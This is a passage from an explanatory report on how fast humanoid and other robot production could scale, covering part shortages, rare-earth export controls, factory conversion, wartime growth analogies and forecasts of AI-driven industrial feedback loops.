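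The finding covers only training, not the computing a robot needs while it works. It also leaves out the computing that developers use to simulate robots and generate artificial data. Epoch omitted many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate well enough how much computing their training used.

Several of the best manipulation models came from companies that train much larger AI models, so a lack of chips probably did not hold robots back. Epoch thinks the main shortage is data, since nobody has a record of physical work comparable to the text on the internet. Tesla is trying to produce one with its practising robots. If this or another method succeeds, developers could increase robot training a hundredfold using existing chips, but those chips would then be unavailable for running AI workers.

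## What limits how fast robot production can grow?

Replacing a billion manual workers would take billions of robots working at today's speeds, and companies will ship perhaps 60,000 humanoids in 2026. Even if better software suddenly made every humanoid useful, factories would still have to build nearly all of those billions, and they would need enough parts.

### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid moves its joints with actuators. Each actuator contains an electric motor and usually a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and in some designs another sensor measures torque, the turning force on the joint. If a joint needs a strong straight-line push, the motor may turn a screw instead.

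McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Sensors account for 10 to 20%, computing for 10 to 15%, and the frame and battery for 5 to 10% each. All the parts for one robot cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000.

Some parts are plentiful because other industries buy so many of them. Denain and Rivière put world output at 7 billion cameras and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each humanoid had a 2 kWh battery, 10 million humanoids would need only 1% of those batteries. For scarcer parts, they calculate how many robots the existing supply would allow:

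**robots per year = world output of the part ÷ number of that part in each robot**

Of the parts in the calculation, reducers limit humanoid production the most. Factories make about 3 million high-precision planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids with six each. These reducers have small gears that circle a central one, and they suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers use a wobbling disc and are common in elbows. Factories make about 2 million of them a year, which is also enough for 500,000 humanoids, at four each. Strain wave reducers use a flexible toothed ring and fit into tight spaces such as wrists. World output of 12 million a year would supply a million humanoids with 12 each.

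| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
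| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

A ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the output of 2025, but JPMorgan's forecast for Unitree implies that the industry would pass it in 2028. The practical ceiling is lower because the calculation counts the whole supply of each part as available for humanoids, while makers of factory arms and other machinery will keep buying reducers. However, Denain and Rivière think they probably underestimated the supply of some parts, because few manufacturers publish their output.

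McKinsey expects the worst shortages in different parts, namely strain wave reducers and planetary roller screws. It thinks cycloidal reducers will be easier to scale up because many industries already use them. The two analyses are compatible, since the other covers current production and McKinsey's covers how hard it is to add more. Very few companies make roller screws, for example, and designers have few alternatives that can carry the same loads.

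Designers can sometimes avoid a scarce part. *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles* (2026) describes a 1.7-metre humanoid's ankle, which uses ball screws instead of reducers. *X2-N* (2026), a humanoid with wheels on its legs, doesn't need torque sensors because the planetary gears in its joints have so little friction that torque can be calculated from the motor's current. But a substitution can create a new shortage. In Denain and Rivière's calculation, a humanoid has 22 joints with reducers. If all 22 used high-precision planetary reducers, the supply would be enough for only about 136,000 robots a year.

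Robots might also manage with less precise parts. Cheap gears have more backlash, the small amount of play between their teeth. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has systematically measured how much backlash a robot's software can compensate for before its work suffers. If software can compensate for a lot, many more factories could make reducers for robots.

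### How quickly reducer output could grow

Making reducers is much easier than making chips. The parts have to be accurate to within micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factory doesn't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with manufacturers' current plans. That would be enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand suddenly soared, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million.

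They expect most of this growth to come from Chinese companies, which accept lower profit margins than the established Japanese ones and often work close to their suppliers and the robot makers. McKinsey is more cautious because a new production line needs expensive machine tools and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve its products.

Suppliers also won't build those lines without large orders, and robots are too expensive to attract many buyers until suppliers produce parts in bulk. A surge in demand would solve that problem quickly, but it would do less to shorten the time needed to install a line and get its products approved.

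### Why dexterous hands lower the ceiling

The calculation assumes a fairly basic humanoid, without very dexterous hands. Tesla's Optimus is more complex. McKinsey counts 78 actuators in it, 28 in the body and 50 in the two hands together, which is about three and a half times the number of reducers in the basic humanoid. Denain and Rivière give a higher figure for the hands, roughly 50 each.

If each of the 50 actuators in a robot's hands needed a strain wave reducer, in addition to the 12 elsewhere in the robot, the world's supply would be enough for only 194,000 humanoids a year instead of a million. With 50 actuators in each hand, it would be enough for 107,000. Fingers also need much smaller reducers than other joints, so existing factories may not be able to make enough of them even with spare capacity.

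Tesla aims to make about a million robots a year, twice as many as the world's reducers could support. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter call. The company has had to create one or make the parts itself. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla approved Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua as mass-production suppliers in September. Yi reports that the hands are still the hardest part of the hardware because they need custom gears and have to last. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can delay the whole robot.

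Many useful robots won't need such hands. Moving boxes and light factory work require much less dexterity, and Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers by improving the software. Hands are therefore a more serious limit for robots meant to do any manual job than for the robots warehouses are likely to buy first.

### Magnets and Chinese export licences

Counting finished motors can hide a shortage of the materials needed to make them. Small, powerful motors need permanent magnets containing neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Many of these magnets also contain a little dysprosium or terbium, two other rare earths that help them keep their strength when hot. China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the processing and refining for magnets, according to McKinsey.

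The world probably makes enough magnets for the next few years of robot production. If each humanoid needed 3 kg of magnets and factories made 250,000 tonnes a year (both rough guesses), making a million humanoids a year would use about 1% of the supply, 10 million would use 12%, and a billion would need 12 times the supply.

The more immediate problem is getting magnets out of China. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets made from them. Magnet exports fell in April and May, and some carmakers had to cut production or close plants, according to Asia Financial's *China Says It'll Approve Rare Earth Licences For ‘Civilian Use’*.

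China announced much wider controls that October. O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) reports that they would have covered furnaces and other technology for making high-performance magnets. This would have made it harder to set up magnet factories outside China. China suspended these controls in November, after President Trump met President Xi, but kept the April licensing rules, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

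Getting a licence has since become easier for some buyers. In December 2025 at least three Chinese magnet makers received general licences, which let them supply a particular customer for a year. But only large Chinese rare-earth companies could apply, and China still refuses exports for foreign military use.

The suspension of the wider controls was due to end in November 2026. China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on the same day. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the United States announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on China, and that China said it reserved the right to respond.

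Musk has said that magnet shortages affected Tesla's production of Optimus, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limits on Chinese magnet supplies among the problems that Tesla still hadn't solved in October 2026. But Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of the year, so export licences have little effect on the current total. They would matter far more if Tesla were expected to supply a large share of future robots.

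### Building and converting factories

Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build with unlimited funding, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Their main evidence for the Chinese figure is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which began trial production eight months after construction started.

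Converting a car plant can save Western companies much of this time. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric cars. Tesla was faster in Fremont. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026, according to Infobae, and workers cleared out the old equipment in 46 days. Tesla announced the first production-quality robots on 21 October, less than six months after the last cars.

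Tesla had installed most of the equipment by October, but reaching full production will take much longer. Musk warned in the summer that output would rise slowly at first because so many of the parts were new.

On a smaller scale, the American company Figure says its line went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Running nonstop, that line would make nearly 9,000 robots a year, but Figure had delivered only just over 350 when it reported this. According to The Robot Report, the company claims its suppliers could support 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years.

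Denain and Rivière use Agility's factory in Oregon to estimate how much floor space robot makers would need. The factory has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make 60% of that, or 6,000 a year, which is about 0.09 robots per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot. At 0.09 robots per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

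The estimate of 110 million square feet depends on Agility getting much closer to its production target. At its actual output of 150 to 500 robots a year, the same calculation would give 1.4 to 4.7 billion square feet. The similar figure for car factories is better evidence that 110 million is realistic for mass production. The estimate doesn't include the factories that would make the reducers and other parts.

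The number of workers needed is also uncertain. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its factory, and at that ratio of staff to floor space, the 20 large factories would need nearly 800,000. They should need fewer, since large factories are more efficient. Even 800,000 would be a small number for a country like China to find.

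Trade rules could make slow Western construction matter more. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds for sale in the United States, unless they qualify for an exemption. Models already approved can stay on sale. Bethel and colleagues note that American factories don't produce the actuators that move humanoids, so subsidies for final assembly alone wouldn't end the country's dependence on imported parts. American buyers could therefore wait years for robots that Chinese buyers could already get.

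### How fast factories grew in wartime

Past emergencies suggest how quickly manufacturers can increase output when governments or other buyers will take everything they make. In the table, a growth rate of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column shows the growth rate after the shock divided by the rate before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
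| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A new industry can grow quickly and still take years to produce much. American synthetic rubber output more than quadrupled each year, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with enormous government funding. Drone makers started in small workshops instead of waiting for large factories, and raised output to more than 2 million drones a year.

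Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, the range in the cases they consider most similar to robots. They imagine a demand shock at the end of 2027, when humanoid output would be about 200,000 a year and growing 2.5-fold annually. Three years of faster growth would give:

**output at the end of 2030 = 200,000 × (2.5 × speed-up)³**

The result is about 9 million humanoids a year with a speed-up of 1.4 and 33 million with 2.2, which they round to 10 to 30 million. The starting point looks reasonable, since production would have to grow only three- to fourfold in 2027 to reach it from the 50,000 to 60,000 forecast for 2026. The higher speed-up is harder to believe because it implies 5.5-fold growth every year, faster than any case in the table. Humanoid production is already growing quickly, so it probably has less room to accelerate than synthetic rubber, which had not been growing.

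### What could factories make by the end of 2030?

Denain and Rivière's final forecast is lower because it accounts for limits on factories and parts. After a shock at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for suppliers to expand, which would leave about two years of rapid growth in humanoid and quadruped production. Drone makers could respond sooner. The table gives yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

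| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

To make more than 15 million humanoids a year, the industry would need unusual luck, especially with reducers, and would probably have to settle for simple hands.

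The lowest humanoid forecast requires output to grow 2- to 2.5-fold a year from 2027, which is slower than American fighter production grew in wartime. Reaching 5 to 10 million humanoids requires 2.9- to 3.7-fold growth a year, which is between the wartime rates for American fighters and tanks. These comparisons support Denain and Rivière's judgement of what is clearly achievable and what is only plausible.

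It would be harder to reach the plausible figures for humanoids and quadrupeds at the same time, because both kinds of robot use planetary reducers. Each humanoid needs six and each quadruped needs four, so making 5 to 10 million humanoids and 8 to 15 million quadrupeds would take 62 to 120 million reducers. That is 21 to 40 times current output, while Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a shock. If customers mostly wanted humanoids, quadruped production would probably have to stay lower.

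The forecast describes what manufacturers could do if robots suddenly became much more useful, and nobody knows whether that will happen by the end of 2027. Without that change, demand would probably limit production, and output might be closer to Smart Analytics Global's forecast of half a million humanoids in 2030. Denain and Rivière also assume that people manage the expansion and build the factories with little help from advanced AI or the robots.

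### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

A much higher estimate came out in January 2025. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argued that converted car factories might be able to make about a billion humanoids a year within five years. He compared the total weight of the two products:

- The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg.
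- A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight of robots would be 1.7 billion.
- If converted factories could make only half as many kilograms of robots as of cars, they would produce about 840 million a year, or roughly a billion.

Todd thinks people would want that many because robots would be cheap. He starts from a price of $100,000 at an output of 10,000 a year and assumes that costs fall 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the price would fall to about $10,000 (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107). He then argues that a robot could eventually cost a tenth of that, because it contains only about a tenth as much material as a car. He doubles the result to $2,000 because parts for fine movement are difficult to make.

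A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year would roughly double that, and electricity would add about $0.03. The AI to direct the robot might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that to fall threefold a year, which would bring it close to a cent after six years. He expects the total to fall below $1 an hour eventually, and perhaps below $0.20.

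The result depends heavily on the 20% figure because the calculation applies it ten times. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%.

Recent prices suggest that 20% isn't too optimistic. Bethel and colleagues report that Unitree cut the price of its quadrupeds from $45,000 to under $2,000 over six years and sells its G1 humanoid for about $13,500. Todd's cost curve would put the average humanoid at nearly $60,000, given 2026's output. But the G1 is a small robot that Unitree sells mostly to universities and developers. McKinsey's range of $30,000 to $150,000 for parts alone suggests that more capable humanoids are still expensive.

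Maintenance could cost more than Todd assumed. The average American car travels about 45,000 miles in three years, while one driven 20 hours a day would travel about a million miles and need perhaps 22 times as many repairs. If a robot's maintenance cost 220% of its price each year, a $10,000 robot would cost about $2.50 an hour to maintain. Todd expects robot repair shops to become as common as car repair shops, which should lower the cost. Even at $2.50 an hour, robots would be much cheaper than workers in rich countries, though not always cheaper than workers in poor ones.

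The weight comparison has bigger problems, because a kilogram of robot contains many more motors and joints than a kilogram of car. Todd accepted that adjusting for this by a factor of two would be reasonable, but said it would hardly change an estimate meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. He also pointed out that light parts may be easier to make.

A factor of two seems far too small given the supply of reducers. Building a billion humanoids a year with six planetary reducers each would take 6 billion reducers a year, 2,000 times current output. Car suppliers could provide some of this capacity, since automatic gearboxes also contain planetary gears. McKinsey reports that one large automotive supplier signed three deals for humanoid actuators in five months. But most car gears are larger and less precise than robot gears, so suppliers would have to replace or adapt much of their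 equipment.

People would also keep buying cars, and car prices would rise if factories made fewer. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still produce half a billion robots a year. That is a good answer if the rest of his estimate holds.

The factories may not be able to convert at all. A reader of Todd's original post argued that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck in making cars, because a large plant depends on several layers of suppliers across the surrounding region. The reader also thought that robots were more like surgical robots or chip-making equipment than cars, and that each would need time-consuming calibration. The reader therefore expected the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

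Tesla's experience supports the point about suppliers, since it prepared its Fremont line within months but still struggles with parts. The comparison with surgical robots seems too pessimistic, because AgiBot has already built 20,000 humanoids and Unitree sells one for less than most new cars.

If each robot had a 2 kWh battery, making a billion robots a year would take 2 billion kWh of batteries, about as much as the world makes now. Doubling battery production would be a huge project, but much easier than increasing reducer production 2,000-fold. Another objection was that a billion robots a year would need ten times as much lithium as the world produces, but this would be true only if the robots had very large batteries.

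Increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years would require tenfold growth every year. Todd acknowledged that manufacturers in the Second World War did not quite grow output that fast. Starting from the 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids expected in 2026 would still require about sevenfold growth each year, compared with 4.65-fold for synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table. Reaching a billion a year within five years therefore looks unachievable without much more advanced AI.

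Todd also gives a slower estimate in case car factories can't convert. If production doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, it would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. At 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years.

### How long it would take to build a billion robots

The number of robots in service matters more than the number made each year. Suppose factories made 10 million humanoids in 2031, which would follow from the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and then doubled production every year. After *n* years they would have made:

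**total robots = 10 million × (2ⁿ − 1)**

| Year | Made that year (millions) | Total made (millions) | In service at year's end if robots last five years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2032 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 2033 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 2034 | 80 | 150 | 150 |
| 2035 | 160 | 310 | 310 |
| 2036 | 320 | 630 | 620 |
| 2037 | 640 | 1,270 | 1,240 |

The total number of robots would pass a billion during 2037. Robot retirements would make little difference by then, because most of the robots would be less than two years old. By the end of that year, there would be enough robots to replace a billion workers if each robot worked at a third of human speed. If each worked at a tenth of human speed, there would be enough in 2039.

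If factories made 10 million robots in 2031 and doubled production every year, the total would pass a billion in 2037. Starting with 2 million robots would delay this by only two years, to 2039. If factories started with 10 million but production grew by 50% a year, the total would pass a billion in 2040.

Doubling production for that long would be very difficult. The 640 million robots of 2037 would weigh about 50 billion kg, less than half as much as the cars the world makes each year, so they wouldn't need an impossible amount of metal. But they would need 3.8 billion planetary reducers, nearly 1,300 times current output, unless designers found ways to use fewer.

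Robots would also have to become much cheaper. On Todd's cost curve, the price of a robot would fall from about $10,700 in 2031 to $2,800 in 2037, when buyers would spend about $1.8 trillion on robots. If the price stayed at Musk's $20,000, the same number of robots would cost nearly $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's current output.

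## Could AI and robots speed up the making of their own hardware?

The production forecasts so far assume that people run the factories. If AI workers could do engineers' jobs and robots could do factory jobs, both could help make the hardware they depend on. AI workers could design better chips, plan factories and manage construction, while robots assembled machines and put up buildings. The new chips would run more AI workers and the new factories would make more robots, so each round of growth could be bigger than the last.

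Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops for chips in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each new chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build the chip factories. The technology loop could start sooner because it doesn't need robots.

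A feedback loop keeps growth going but doesn't necessarily speed it up. Whether growth speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. If *r* is 1, output keeps doubling at a steady rate. If it is higher, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The human population, for example, took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 to 6.4 billion, because more people also meant more ideas for producing food.

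Davidson and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 4 for chip technology, so doubling all the research done so far would make chips 16 times as good (2⁴). They start from about 5, based on past progress, and take 60% of it because AI would replace only the thinking part of research. They double the result because better chips also allow smarter AI, then lower it because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. For chip production, *r* should be at least 1, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and higher if the robots also improve. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating growth at roughly 65% for the technology loop alone and 80% for the production loop alone. These estimates leave out regulation and other human choices that could slow growth.

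### The arithmetic of doubling

Even a loop that doesn't accelerate can produce a lot of robots if each doubling is short:

**robots after *t* years = robots at the start × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)**

Growing from 10 million robots to a billion takes 6.6 doublings. That would take 6.6 years if the number of robots doubled every year, and 13 years if it doubled every two. These doubling times apply when all the robots make more robots and factories. If half of them picked fruit or cleaned offices instead, each doubling would take about twice as long.

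The doubling time could also fall as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, assume that robots would multiply twice as fast if they cost half as much to make. They find that costs halved after about 3 doublings of production in the economy as a whole, 2 to 10 in farming and only 0.2 in computer chips, an outlier. They expect 1 to 5 for robots. The table shows how long it would then take to go from 10 million robots to a billion.

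| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Years if the first doubling takes 6 months | Years if it takes 1 year | Years if it takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never halves | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If robot makers learn from experience at the economy's average rate, that learning shortens the wait by less than a third. How long the first doubling takes matters more, unless robot makers learn much faster than most industries have.

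### First stage: people directed by AI

*The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, AI can do mental work but robots can't yet do most physical work, so AI directs people. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them on the job. AI could also redesign a factory's processes or coordinate thousands of people on a building project.

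Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold. *The industrial explosion*, a shorter post about the same research, expects this "within a few years". The estimate multiplies three gains:

- Bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best would double output.
- Running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it.
- Moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again.

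Multiplying the two gains gives 12, which they round to 10. They base the first gain on studies of output within firms, in which workers three standard deviations above the average produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. They base the second on firms two standard deviations above the average, which were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. But the best firms also tend to have better machines and workers, so AI couldn't close the whole gap through management alone, and multiplying the two gains probably counts some of the same advantage twice.

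The third gain is about the right size. If 1.5 to 2.5 billion of the world's 3.5 billion workers do mainly manual work, moving everyone else into manual jobs would multiply the number of manual workers by 1.4 to 2.3. But the new manual workers would need tools and machines, which someone would have to make first.

A tenfold rise is also impossible wherever the speed of the machines limits output. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines already run near or above their planned capacity, so directing staff better couldn't produce ten times as many wafers. Construction sites and badly run factories have more room to improve. The tenfold figure is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate for physical work in general than as a forecast for chips or robots.

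### Second stage: factories that double in about a year

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would copy itself by making the parts, the machines that make the parts, and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast such a network could double using today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

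Their preferred method compares the value of factories with what they produce:

**doubling time = value of the factories and machines ÷ value they add in a year**

American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would take about two years to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to between six months and a year. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, roughly half the total, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for that.

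The other method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to one or two years, because a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and rapid growth would mean paying for whole new factories up front. They then lower it to about a year or less, arguing that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

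This second estimate depends on robots much better than today's. At a third of human speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do about $33,000 worth of work a year and take three years to pay back $100,000. Its earnings would also fall as robots became common and drove down the price of manual work.

The first method covers factories but not the mines, power stations and ports they rely on. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, by the physicist Damon Binder, addresses this gap with American government data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder combines this with how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every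 year without any new technology.

Binder's result makes the one-year figure more credible, but it is a maximum growth rate. People would want to consume some of the output, and today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to grow that fast right away. Davidson and Hadshar also give inconsistent figures, with about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. One year looks like the fast end of a reasonable range for the first doubling.

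### Third stage: much smaller machines

In the last stage, microscopic machines would build things from very small parts. Small machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their volume and can take in material more quickly. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the limit on how fast this copying could be. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions a pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, which is nearly one doubling a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines able to rebuild a modern economy might eventually double in days or weeks.

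They get a similar answer by extending the experience curves. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times the number built by 2025. By the time that many exist, their middle assumption about learning gives a doubling time of a few hours. Their most aggressive assumption gives less than a second, which shows how unreliable it is to extend these curves so far.

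Animals such as fruit flies show that fast self-copying is physically possible. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, and engineers have nothing close to a machine that could copy itself and also build a factory. Forecasts of the first billion robots therefore shouldn't assume that such machines will exist.

### If a superintelligence ran the expansion

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects much faster growth if a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is in charge. Responding to Todd's car-factory estimate, he guessed that planning how existing factories would make a million robots a year could take about a week, and that carrying out the plan might take six months. He guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

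His main argument is that companies facing the same physical obstacles move at very different speeds. SpaceX seems to have progressed about five times as fast as Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, and he thinks a superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, as Musk is ahead of his typical competitors. The comparison is good evidence that slow companies waste a lot of time, but weaker evidence that the fastest company could speed up another five times, because SpaceX may already have removed many avoidable delays.

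Todd guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than people have in the past. Kokotajlo's forecast falls inside that range. Getting from 60,000 humanoids a year to a billion takes 14 doublings, so doing it in a year means doubling production every 26 days. That is about six times as fast as American production of synthetic rubber grew in the Second World War, and nine times as fast as production of fighter planes did. If the speed-up were only twofold, the same growth would take three to five years.

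Denain and Rivière think robots that build robots would eventually be crucial, by helping to construct factories, make parts and produce training data, but only once many capable robots were in service. Their staffing estimate for making 10 million humanoids a year, scaled up to a billion, implies 4 to 12 million workers for final assembly, whom China could find without robots. Early robots would therefore add little to the labour supply, though they could run night shifts and do jobs where skilled workers were scarce.

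AI managers and engineers could help speed up hardware production much earlier than robots could, because they need only chips. Most of the gap between Epoch's forecast and Kokotajlo's therefore comes from disagreement over how much time better decisions could save.

### Which delays could more intelligence shorten?

Speeding up part of a project helps only so much. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a rule from computing called Amdahl's law:

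**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *S*)**

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *S* is how many times faster that share gets. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole project would go only 1.65 times as fast. Even if that 40% took no time, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast.

AI seems able to speed up a large share of robot factory construction in the West. Fast Chinese projects take six to nine months with the same physical technology, so at least 60% of the usual Western time is avoidable in principle. Removing that time would make Western construction roughly three to four times as fast, while the gain in China would be smaller.

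The rest of the Chinese schedule is harder to compress. Denain and Rivière point out that setting up the production line matters more than constructing the building. The company has to install precision equipment, qualify it (prove that it reliably makes parts to the required accuracy) and develop the production process. AI could plan the layout in advance and find the cause of a fault sooner. But someone still has to run the machines and measure the parts, and testing whether a gearbox lasts for thousands of hours takes a long time however skilled the engineer is.

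AI could write a permit application in minutes, but approval is slow because officials and courts decide when to grant it and local residents can object. A government that badly wanted more factories could shorten this delay, and Kokotajlo assumes that it would. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder thinks roughly annual doubling would be possible even under heavy regulation.

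Chip factories would be harder to speed up. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by someone who spent more than three years developing and deploying AI in chip factories, considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. It forecasts that even if humanoid robots were also available immediately, output of advanced chips would grow 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14% otherwise. After three years, output would have risen 59–65% instead of 48%.

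The 14% baseline looks low, since Epoch's figures imply that output of advanced wafers grew about 50% in 2025, partly through fuller use of existing factories. The conclusion that AI would add little within three years is more plausible. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so most factories that AI helped plan from the start would open after those three years.

Those factories would also need ASML's lithography machines. According to *Counting Atoms*, a self-published series by Theo Saville, ASML makes 48 EUV machines a year, and doubling that would take five to seven years because the German company Zeiss has to polish the machines' mirrors to atomic flatness. Saville argues that the polishing physically can't go faster. If he is right, that limits how soon Zeiss can finish one mirror, but Zeiss could still polish more mirrors at once with more equipment and trained staff.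 Similarly, Saville notes that each gas turbine blade takes 48 to 72 hours to solidify, but that can't by itself explain a queue of several years for turbines.

AI and robots could help make mirrors for lithography machines by building more polishing equipment and, eventually, by doing the work of the technicians who run it. They would have to build and test that equipment before it produced any usable mirrors. In the meantime, better chip designs could get more computing out of each wafer, so the technology loop could continue even while the supply of lithography machines grew slowly.

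Mining has the longest delays. Saville estimates that expanding existing copper mines takes 4 to 6 years and opening new deposits takes 10 to 15. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 1,000-fold in the ten years before the first of those new mines opened.

Davidson and Hadshar don't expect raw materials to be a lasting limit, because past shortages led people to use less, find substitutes or mine more efficiently. They add that the human body is made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so a capable robot shouldn't need rare ones. But people had decades to adapt to those shortages, and annual doubling would allow much less time. The supply of metal matters less for the first billion robots than for Binder's larger claim that the whole physical economy could double every year.

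### Can millions of researchers work on one problem?

AI might shorten some of these delays by inventing better methods. The world's chips could have run about 270 million AI workers in mid-2026, so if AI could do engineering research, there would be no shortage of engineers. But Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research projects might not be able to use that many at once.

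Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, begins by distinguishing making goods from making discoveries. With twice the workers and machines, a company can always make at least twice as much by doing the same thing twice. But two research teams that design the same machine have produced only one design. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

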